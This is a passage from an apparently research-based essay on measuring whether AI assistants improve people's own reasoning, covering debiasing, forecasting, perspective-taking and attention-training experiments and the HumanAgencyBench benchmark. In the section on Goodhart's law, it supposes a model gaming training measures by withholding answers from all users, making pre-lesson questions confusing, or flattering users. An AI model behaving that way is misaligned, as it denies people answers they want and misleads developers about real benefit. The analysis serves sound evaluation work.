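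As Trattner warns, the Brier score also depends on how well people separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who says 90% and is right nine times out of ten scores 0.09, while someone who says 60% and is right six times out of ten scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. If an assistant teaches its users more facts, their scores can improve even if their judgement of their own certainty doesn't, so researchers should report calibration separately. They also have to ask for probabilities, because a slider from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't produce them, even if a computer converts its position to a number between 0 and 1.

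### Perspective-taking and attention

Researchers can test whether someone understands another person's view by checking with that person. The union representative in the pay dispute could predict how the manager would rate ten possible offers, and the manager could rate them privately. A smaller gap between the two sets of ratings would mean her predictions were more accurate. The psychologist William Ickes developed a similar method in which people watch a recorded conversation and guess what a speaker was thinking at particular moments. Researchers then compare the guesses with the thoughts the speaker wrote down.

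A user can predict someone's views accurately without understanding that person. If the representative and the manager happen to agree, she can predict his views by assuming he thinks as she does. She can also do well by guessing what managers in general want. A good test therefore includes people who differ from the user and from the stereotype of their group. Questionnaires that ask people how often they try to see the other side avoid this problem, but they measure reported effort rather than accuracy.

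In a common laboratory test of attention, people see digits one at a time and press a key for every digit except 3. The test is precise, but people can make fewer errors just by slowing down, and few jobs resemble it. Measures closer to ordinary life include messaging people at random times to ask whether their minds are on what they are doing, and recording how long a student works before switching apps. These measures vary more because they depend on how interesting the work is and who else is in the room. If an assistant improved students' laboratory scores but they switched apps as often as before, it would have only trained them to do the test.

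### What can distort the result

Practice effects explain much of the improvement in the worked example, where people gained 8 points without any AI. Two versions of a test may also not be equally hard. Trattner suggests giving half the people question set A first and the other half set B first.

Asking people whether they have improved doesn't work well. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people using tools such as ChatGPT did better at logical reasoning than people working alone but consistently overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. People can also misjudge their performance after they stop using AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted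 Task Performance*, people who had used AI rated their success on a later unaided task higher than the control group rated its own, but they did not perform reliably better.

Dropout can make an effect appear where there is none. If only the better half of the people who practised alone came back after a month, their average would be about 74 instead of 58, and the assistant would look very harmful by comparison. Dropout was uneven in the experiment by Churina and colleagues. Between 67% and 75% of people in three of the groups returned, but only 45.8% returned in the group that had searched for evidence on their own. The researchers had also recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. It did best on the new claims, perhaps because practising alone works, or partly because its weaker members left. Churina and colleagues think its lead holds under pessimistic assumptions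 about who dropped out. People also rated its follow-up session, in which they judged unfamiliar claims without any tool, well below all the others, so the most demanding training may be the hardest to study.

Teaching to the test is a particular risk with assistants, because they can give endless practice on one kind of puzzle. A user who has seen 40 versions of the bat-and-ball problem will get the next one right, whether or not their reasoning has improved. The best protection is a test that the assistant's makers haven't seen, with some problems that look nothing like the practice problems.

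### Grading the assistant instead

Experiments on people are slow, so researchers also measure how assistants behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own futures. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 of them. Another model graded each reply by deducting points from a starting score of 10.

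| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, without steering her towards money or convenience | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in her message without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Not making a major life decision for her | 39.2% |
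| Encourage Learning | Helping her work out an answer without stating it | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become her partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that she left out | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on encouraging learning, at 62.0%, while the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. Most models gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer at the end. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores show how models performed in 2025.

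The imaginary users in the learning test asked for guidance without a direct answer, so the test doesn't show whether a model should teach someone who hasn't asked. In the decision test, the user begs the model to decide for her, and the model loses points if it does. That scoring assumes her consent doesn't justify deciding for her. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what agency requires, and their human graders disagreed too. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the AI grader's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

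More importantly, nobody learned anything in these tests, because the users weren't real. A model could get full marks for its guiding questions and still leave real students confused. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to study how such behaviour affects people.

Laukkonen and colleagues likewise separate measures of a model's abilities from measures of its effect on users. One measure they propose for users is "scaffolded success", which requires the assistant to help the user complete the task while building the skills she needs to do it alone eventually, or to supervise it as an expert would. By this standard, the assistant in the worked example fails despite the 85, at least compared with ordinary practice.

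A lasting gain in reasoning is a much better definition of success than a finished essay, but nobody can measure it at the end of a conversation. Even if a user's score later rises from 50 to 55, she can't know that she wouldn't have reached 58 without the assistant. Only a comparison between groups with and without the assistant can show whether it helped. Because long studies are difficult, Laukkonen and colleagues also want quicker signs, such as an immediate change in how competent or independent a user feels. But AI users often feel more competent than they are, so researchers would first have to show that conversations with these signs lead to better unaided performance months later.

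### When the measure becomes the target

Quick measures are attractive partly because companies can train models on them. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour the measure's designers never wanted. A measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

In the HumanAgencyBench learning test, a model loses 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for not asking guiding questions. A model trained to maximise that score might learn to end every reply with a question and hold back answers from everyone, including the frightened woman with the screening result. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not use the benchmark's scores as optimisation targets.

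Training on users' real improvement would be safer, but it could still go wrong. If the score is a user's result after a lesson minus their result before it, a model can raise it by making the first questions confusing. If the score is how competent users feel, a model can raise it by flattering them. A company that trains on any such measure needs to keep a separate set of tests out of training. It should also track the downsides for users, such as wasted time and answers they wanted but didn't get.

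### Catching the assistant's mistakes

One could object that testing people without AI is artificial. Hardly anyone does long division by hand at work, and a person who will always have an assistant needs to be good at using one. On this view, researchers should measure how well people perform with an assistant, including whether they notice when it is wrong.

This is a fair objection to relying on unaided tests alone, but a simple aided score doesn't measure the user's skill either. If a company released a better model, the 85 in the worked example might rise to 95 even if users had learned nothing. To isolate the user's contribution, researchers have to give everyone the same assistant and make it wrong some of the time.

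Suppose an AI assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80. A second user spots 10 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrules 4 correct answers, so she gets 86. A third spots 15 errors but overrules 25 correct answers, so he gets 70. The third user catches the most errors but would have scored higher by accepting every answer. That is why Trattner wants researchers to report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, and to vary the correctness of the advice independently of the difficulty of the question.

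A full study would train one group with the assistant and another without it, then test both on new problems, with and without AI. This would also show whether the ability to solve problems alone is connected to the ability to solve them with AI. MIT Horizon's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI* argues that it often takes a fair amount of learning to tell whether an AI's answer is any good. If so, people who get better at solving problems alone should also get better at catching the AI's errors. If they don't, the case for unaided tests is weaker, at least for people who seldom have to manage without an assistant.

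The test gets harder to run as assistants improve. If an assistant is wrong twice in 100 answers, a user who accepts everything scores 98, and researchers learn little from how she handles two mistakes. They could plant 20 mistakes, but people who keep finding errors become suspicious and may check far more carefully than they would at home. A more realistic study would show each person only one or two errors and recruit thousands of people.

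## Experiments on debiasing and reasoning training

Psychologists were trying to train people out of reasoning errors long before AI assistants existed. Their experiments show roughly how much a good lesson can improve people's reasoning without AI help, and how much of that improvement lasts.

The first attempts at debiasing went badly. In 1982, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed efforts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is people's feeling, after learning an outcome, that they knew it all along. Warning people about a bias did very little, even when they were told its direction. Long training with personal feedback did better, mainly against overconfidence. In a 1980 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions at a sitting, said how sure they were of each answer, and then saw how their confidence compared with their results. Those who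 started out badly calibrated improved, mostly after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over to only some other kinds of question.

### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had more success in 1984 with a single instruction. In an earlier experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty had read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Each side found more flaws in the study that contradicted its view and came away with more extreme views. Lord and his colleagues repeated the experiment with added instructions. Telling students to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared among students told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

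The students made their judgements right after reading the instruction, so the experiment shows that a well-chosen prompt can help, but not that anyone learned to make better judgements without it.

Similar prompts don't always help. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment on police investigations with 293 people. Researchers encouraged some of them to try to disprove their own beliefs about a suspect, to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect, or to do both. None of this made people judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, or gave people so much to think about that they fell back on intuition. People told to try to prove themselves wrong also had to work out how, whereas Lord and his colleagues told students exactly what to imagine. In addition, people can weigh the evidence even-handedly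 and still blame the wrong person.

### Statistics and counting

In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested whether students use statistics outside the classroom. Interviewers phoned students at the start or end of a statistics course and pretended to be doing a survey about sport. They asked, for example, why a baseball player who has a brilliant first season usually does worse in his second. A good statistical answer is that a brilliant season is partly luck, and the player is unlikely to be as lucky again. Students gave this kind of answer more often at the end of the course than at the start. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, put the effect at d = 0.48 and 0.42 on two sports questions. That is impressive, since the students didn't know they were being tested, but the training was a whole course and the interviewers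 didn't call back months later. Fong and Nisbett tested retention in a 1991 study. People could apply a statistical lesson to a new subject straight away, but two weeks later they did better on the subject they had practised than on a new one.

A narrower skill takes less time to teach. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published a computer tutorial of under two hours that taught people either to turn percentages into counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, or to put the percentages into Bayes' theorem. Both groups could solve new problems, but those taught to use counts did better immediately and retained more of the skill over the following weeks. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio reported a similar result with 113 students. Those taught the theorem did as well as the others at first but solved fewer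 problems four weeks later.

A larger experiment had less encouraging results for counting on its own. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four half-hour computer lessons or to no lesson. All came back about eight weeks later. The table gives the estimated share of problems that a student with average maths grades would solve.

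| Lesson | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Counting people | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Counting people with a "double tree" | 15% | 72% | 57% |

After eight weeks, students who had learned only to count were just 9 points ahead of students who had learned nothing, and did no better than those who had learned the probability tree in ordinary school textbooks, which uses no counts. Students who had learned the double tree did much better. For the woman with the screening result, the double tree would start with 1,000 people and split them into 10 who are ill and 990 who are healthy. It would then split the ill into 8 who test positive and 2 who test negative, and the healthy into 99 and 891. Finally, it would regroup everyone by test result, giving 107 positives and 893 negatives, so she could see in one picture that 8 of the 107 people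 who test positive are ill.

These results make teaching look less worthwhile than the rule of thumb about when to teach suggested, because that rule assumed a 10-minute lesson. With the same invented figures, she would face 5 risks without reliable help. The double tree raises her chance of solving each by about 32 percentage points, so she would solve 1.6 more of them. To justify a half-hour lesson, each correct answer would have to be worth nearly 20 minutes of her time, up from 3. A correct answer may be worth that much for a decision about surgery, but not for most leaflets.

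### A detective game and a video

Much of the recent optimism about debiasing comes from two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the experiments and chose which biases they addressed.

In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases: confirmation bias (looking for and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behaviour that their situation explains), and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people). About two-thirds, chosen at random, then played a computer game for about an hour, while the rest watched a half-hour video. Everyone took a second version of the test immediately afterwards, and 196 took a third version online eight weeks later.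 The second experiment, with 238 people and a 12-week delay, covered three other biases, including anchoring (letting the first number one hears pull one's estimate towards it).

In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour called Terry Hughes and has to make decisions based on little evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player finds out how biased her own decisions were. She then practises on new problems and gets immediate feedback on her answers. In the video, actors demonstrate the same biases, which are explained along with ways to avoid them. Viewers make no decisions, so they get no feedback.

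| Fall in overall bias (Cohen's d) | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 1.68 | 1.11 (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second experiment, game | 1.74 | 1.16 (12 weeks) |
| Second experiment, video | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These improvements are very large for an hour's training, but they are measured against people's own earlier scores. Neither experiment had an untrained group to rule out practice effects, which improved the scores of Steib and colleagues' untrained students by about 10 points.

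The comparison between the game and the video is safer because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Eight weeks after the first experiment, players' bias scores were 35% lower than at the start and viewers' were 20% lower. Twelve weeks after the second, the reductions were 24% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback and practice probably explain some of the game's advantage, but the game also took twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out. Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why the game worked better. More play may not have been the reason, since half the players in the first experiment stopped after one level and improved about as much as those who finished.

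Right after training in the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 at recognising biases in examples, while players scored 59. Yet the viewers' own answers were more biased than the players'. People can evidently learn what confirmation bias is and still commit it, so an assistant may not make its users less biased just by explaining biases to them.

The players also improved on problems they hadn't practised. The game taught three of the test's six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and eight weeks later players still did better than before on the other three (d = 0.65). This is near transfer, since all six kinds were in the same test. One of the three kinds the game taught was Wason's card task. Oaksford and Chater think people's usual answer to it is sensible, so players may partly have been learning to answer as the researchers would.

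### The racing team

A common objection to debiasing is that people correct for a bias only when they know somebody is checking. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested this by giving the Terry Hughes game to business students at HEC Paris. Before or after playing it, the students worked through a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the class, and nobody mentioned the game.

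In the case, each student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day, when the engine may fail, or withdraw and accept a certain loss. The story and the prize money favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and another, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at which they haven't. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost sure to fail. NASA faced a similar decision before it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

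Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the published abstract gives 19%, which matches the two rates. The game seems to have changed the decision of about 13 in every 100 students, though most who had played it still raced.

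Students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, so keener or more careful students may have picked earlier dates. The trained students scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, though the training game might have caused that. To check for self-selection, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, who should have been much alike. The difference was larger in this group, with 48% of the trained students choosing to race, compared with 73% of the untrained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the estimate is rough because the group was small.

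The evidence on retention is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% raced. They did not do reliably worse than students who had played more recently, but the group was too small to show that they did better than students with no training.

When students wrote down their reasons, those who had played the game gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 among those who had not) but not significantly more arguments against it. The game may have made them less easily impressed by the attractive option without making them better at thinking of what could go wrong. But some may have decided first and found the arguments afterwards.

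### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence from real events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it from 2011 to 2015 as an entry in a forecasting tournament that was also funded by IARPA. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a course in probability that took under an hour. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar things had happened before and to average several estimates.

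Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.20, a 10% improvement would bring her to 0.18. This gain is small, but it came from less than an hour of teaching and lasted through months of questions that nobody knew the answers to when the course was written. The volunteers had signed up to forecast for a year, so they were unusually motivated. They were also using the training for the task it covered, so the results don't show whether they became better calibrated about decisions in their own lives.

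Reasoning skills learned in one area may not carry over to others. Morewedge and colleagues mention research on weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. According to EducationHQ, the educational psychologist John Sweller argues that no teaching method has been shown to produce critical thinking. In his view, people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it.

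### Averages and outliers

Sweller's claim is too strong, but the average effects of teaching critical thinking are modest. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 effects from studies of such teaching at all levels of education and found an average gain of about 0.30 standard deviations on general critical-thinking tests. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help.

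The newest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), focuses more specifically on biases and covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was g = 0.26 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. This may be an overestimate, because all 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of distortion from their methods, and there were some signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

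*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by two members of the review team, reports that games worked better than lectures, that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. But it describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge". The Terry Hughes game, which reduced confirmation bias in Pittsburgh and apparently in Paris, therefore looks like an exception.

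Short training videos can have no effect on a bias. People who read a simplified account of scientific research tend to become too confident that they can judge it themselves, which researchers call the easiness effect. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a four-and-a-half-minute animation that explained this effect in detail didn't reduce it. People watched the animation at home and may not have paid much attention, which could also happen with an assistant's lesson.

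At the other extreme, Bishop and colleagues' critical-thinking course at an American university lasted a semester. The teacher introduced each rule with a case that almost everyone gets right. For opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up, the case was someone who is offered three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Once students had agreed that this was silly, they spent the rest of the term spotting the same mistake in harder cases. The teacher mixed problems involving different rules so that students had to work out which rule applied. When they overlooked an opportunity cost, he could ask whether the problem was like the envelopes.

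Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students on this course with 284 on other philosophy courses. Each student rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). One bad argument was about sunk costs, which are time or money already spent that can't be recovered. The trained students' average rating of it fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others' stayed at 5.5. Sixteen months later, with new questions, the trained students rated the sunk-cost argument 1.9 on average and the others rated it 4.2. The researchers report effects of d = 0.83 or more at this follow-up for four of the five rules they taught. The fifth, about the gambler's fallacy, was too easy for anyone to improve on.

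The effect of this training lasted longer in adults than that of any other training described here, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Students chose their own courses, only 28 trained students answered after 16 months, and each rule was tested with a single question in the same format as before. The trained students also became slightly more sceptical of a good argument, so they may have rejected bad arguments partly because they had become more sceptical of arguments in general.

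One experiment suggests that such gains can last. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* taught high-school students to avoid causal illusions, such as concluding that a useless remedy works because most people who take it recover. Six months later, the training still helped on a different task.

### The bias blind spot

People who would benefit from training may not see why they need it. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people who read descriptions of common biases thought the biases affected the average American more than them. This is partly because people judge others by their actions but look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they find only what feel like good reasons.

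Being clever doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that people with large blind spots took less notice of advice and learned less from debiasing training.

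This is a problem for an assistant that teaches only on request. The overconfident investor will never choose a setting that corrects overconfidence, because he doesn't think he is overconfident. His overconfidence may even lead him to refuse a lesson, though that doesn't entitle the assistant to ignore his refusal.

A better response is to offer the training without requiring people to admit a fault. HEC Paris told its students that the game could improve their "managerial decision making ability", and all but two of 318 volunteered. Playing it also reduced the blind spot. In Pittsburgh, the reduction was still large for players eight weeks later (d = 0.89) and smaller for viewers (d = 0.49). An assistant could offer to keep score of the investor's predictions for a month. He might well accept, expecting to do well, and could then check that expectation against his own results.

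### What an assistant could copy

Immediate feedback on the user's own answers is the feature with the most support, from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff to the recent review. Assistants are well suited to giving it because they can respond to a particular mistake. If the woman with the screening result answers "80%", the assistant can point out that she has counted the ill people who test positive but forgotten the healthy people who also do. But the assistant has to let her answer first, and most people ask an assistant a question to avoid working out the answer themselves.

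**Varied practice** matters because people often know a rule but fail to notice that it applies. Bishop and colleagues built most of their course around such practice. An assistant could offer it over months, using whatever the user brings. When the woman later asks about software that flags students' essays as plagiarised, it could ask whether this reminds her of the screening test. Steib and colleagues used the plagiarism example with law students. If the software catches 23% of plagiarised essays, wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and 5% of all essays are plagiarised, a flagged essay has only a 38% chance of being plagiarised.

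**Prompts at the moment of decision** are the easiest for an assistant to copy, because it is present for real choices more often than a classroom teacher is. If a manager asks for help writing up why he wants to hire a candidate he liked, the assistant could ask how he would have judged her answers if he had disliked her. To improve his own reasoning as well, the assistant would have to prompt him less often over time and see whether he starts to ask himself the question. None of these experiments tested this gradual withdrawal of prompts.

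The evidence for these features is uneven. Several independent groups have found that people can learn to count cases, but this is a small skill, and the evidence for the best way to teach it comes mainly from one large experiment. The forecasting result comes from one project, though it held in four separate years. The Pittsburgh and Paris experiments share two authors and used the same proprietary game, so other researchers can't just download it and repeat the experiments. The Paris result also depends on one decision in one business case. One of the researchers taught the course that produced the 16-month result, and a different teacher's students might not remember the envelopes.

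## Experiments on perspective-taking and attention

Debiasing training teaches people to handle evidence better. Working out what another person thinks is a different problem, because much of the evidence is available only to that person. Attention is a separate problem too, because a ringing phone can distract even someone who concentrates well.

### Imagining, sympathising and being right

"Perspective-taking" can mean imagining being someone else, feeling more sympathy for them, or correctly predicting what they will do. A person can do any one of these without the others. The union representative in the pay dispute might sympathize with the manager, for example, and still not predict that he will accept a 4% rise but not a shorter week. Most experiments haven't checked whether people's guesses about someone else were right.

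In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining being another person helps people judge that person more accurately. About two-thirds of the 336 people they first surveyed predicted that it would. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged which emotion a stranger's face showed, whether a smile was genuine or whether someone on video was lying. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, to imagine being the person they were looking at. These participants tried harder and took longer, but they did slightly worse than those who got no such instruction (d = −0.26).

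People can learn little from a stranger's face, so the next nine experiments mostly used couples, or strangers who had just talked. Couples predicted how their partners felt about bowling or doing the dishes, for example, and strangers guessed which jokes the other person would find funny. Imagining the other person's view didn't reliably help either, and it made the answers slightly worse on one of the three scoring methods.

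The instruction did make people less self-centred. In one puzzle, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red one. People told to take Vicki's perspective were less likely to make the mistake of saying that she would look in the red container. But ignoring one's own view improves accuracy only when the other person's view is different. A woman who shares her husband's taste in films may be worse at predicting which ones he will like if she tries to imagine a man's point of view.

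### Asking instead

In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were that person. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the person did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
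|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly worked. The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 among those who imagined could be due to chance, but their guesses were also further from the truth on average, and that difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

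Unsurprisingly, people did better after hearing their partner's answers, though they still had to turn those answers into numbers on a seven-point scale. They did no better than anyone else on statements they hadn't discussed. The finding about confidence is more useful. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had imagined their partner's views were about as confident as people who had asked. Imagining didn't reliably make people more confident, and in the experiments with strangers it made them less so.

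These experiments tested a single instruction, so they don't rule out that people can learn to read others better. In 1995, Carol Marangoni, William Ickes and colleagues used Ickes's thought-guessing test with recorded counselling sessions. People who were told the clients' actual thoughts during the test improved more than those who weren't. A 2012 review by Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues found that practice and feedback helped people judge others more accurately. This fits the debiasing research, where feedback on people's own answers also worked well.

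### Talking to a language model

Most of the recent experiments with language models measured whether people became more sympathetic. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, had a model lead people through a refugee's journey. At each stage, such as leaving home or reaching a border, it asked what they were thinking and feeling. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, this raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale in Britain and by 12.6 points in Kenya. People's general opinion of refugees, such as how warm and trustworthy they seemed, didn't reliably change.

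In a third experiment, the researchers questioned people again two weeks later and estimated an effect on support of 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that governments and charities could use such conversations to increase support for refugees. That would be persuasion, since nobody tested whether participants had learned anything true about what refugees think.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party. Sometimes the chatbot took an unexpected position, for example by posing as a Republican but agreeing with a Democrat about tariffs. People whose chatbot posed as an agreeable member of the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party, on a 100-point scale, than people whose chatbot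 posed as an agreeable member of their own. They also placed the other party's views about 11 points closer to their own. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

The 11 points are a change in what people believed about the other party. The researchers could have checked whether those beliefs became more accurate, but they didn't compare the guesses with real partisans' views. The guesses may well have improved, because people often exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. But the agreeable Republican was invented, and if people change their view of a whole party after talking to one fictional member, a chatbot could mislead them just as easily.

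An AI can also argue with the user. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a subject such as postal voting. Most debated an AI, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among those who argued against their own view, people who debated the AI reported less understanding of the other side than the essay writers did (d = 0.53). One likely reason is that the AI defended the view they already held, so they heard their own side's arguments again. After two sessions two weeks apart, people who had debated the AI rated their general tendency to see others' points of view about the same as before.

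Understanding opponents and feeling warmer towards them may be quite separate. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 students argue about divisive issues without any AI. Some had to defend the side they disagreed with, and judges tried to spot them. Fooling the judges presumably takes some knowledge of how opponents think. Pretending made students feel warmer towards their opponents, but those who fooled the judges didn't warm more than those who failed.

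About two weeks later, the warmer feelings had lasted among students who had debated someone live but faded among those who had only written arguments. This may be because a live opponent makes people think harder. But the writing sessions took place in a later term, shortly after the 2024 presidential election, so the timing could also explain the difference.

### Coaching people to listen

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of a skill. 968 people each had three short conversations with a model playing someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. An AI coach gave some of them feedback between conversations, but they wrote their own replies. Coaching raised their empathy scores by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for two videos that lasted about a minute and a half in total.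 Another model scored the conversations, and 150 people who compared pairs of them mostly preferred the ones it had scored higher.

People who described themselves as empathetic did no better than others. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown that they understood their partner, but by the model's ratings only 9% had done so effectively. This is another reason not to rely on users' reports that an assistant has made them more understanding.

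The coach taught people to acknowledge feelings, give less unrequested advice and invite the other person to say more. The last of these is a way of getting someone's perspective, which is what helped in the experiment with couples. But Kumar and colleagues scored how supportive the replies were, not whether people had correctly understood their partner. All three conversations also took place with a machine, in one session. The gain in unaided performance is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it would last a month or help with a real friend.

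Models can also rewrite what people say to each other. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, a model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing online about gun control. Their partners thought the conversations went better, and people's views on guns didn't change. This shows how people perform with help, since the model supplied the considerate wording. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) warns that political discussion can become less hostile with a model's help while the views expressed become more extreme. A polite message is therefore weak evidence that its sender understands the other side.

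### "What did she mean?"

Many people ask an assistant to interpret someone else's behavior. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor being unusually cold in two meetings. The facts supported several explanations, but only 9 of the 72 replies left the matter open. The others settled on one explanation, or gave advice that made sense only if one was true. One model concluded that a woman who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another date was probably interested.

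This was a small study of models from March 2025. One researcher classified the replies, and the study didn't test how they affected anyone. But an assistant that supplies an imagined viewpoint may well make users more confident without making them more accurate. It has usually heard only the user's side, and the couples' experiment suggests that people are bad at noticing when their method isn't working. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by Epley and Eyal, concludes that asking the other person is the most widely effective way to be more accurate.

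So an assistant could give the employee two or three explanations for her supervisor's coldness, say that it can't tell which is right, and help her word a question to him. To build her skill as well, it could ask her to write down the answer she expects and later compare it with what he says. Doing this several times would give her feedback that she can't get from imagining his perspective alone.

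Asking won't always work. The manager in the pay dispute has good reason to hide the highest offer he would make, and an employee may be afraid to ask her supervisor anything. In such cases the assistant can help find other evidence, such as what the manager accepted in earlier disputes, but it should still present its conclusion as a guess.

### Exercises for attention

Companies have long sold exercises for the mind. A typical one trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The player hears a series of letters and presses a key whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. As she improves, the gap grows to three or four places. The training is meant to also help her concentrate at work.

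*Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (2016), by Simons, Boot and colleagues, reviewed the research that brain-training companies cited. People clearly got better at the exercises, but there was less evidence that they improved at similar tasks, and little that they improved at very different tasks or in everyday life. Many of the studies had serious flaws, and none followed all the practices that Simons and his colleagues considered essential. In January 2016, the maker of Lumosity, a popular set of brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle US government charges that it had deceived customers about the games' benefits.

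Later reviews reached much the same conclusion. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on working-memory training in 2016. They found improvements on similar memory tasks but no convincing evidence of benefits for reading, arithmetic or intelligence when the comparison group did another activity. In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training and found that far transfer practically disappeared once they accounted for placebo effects and unpublished results.

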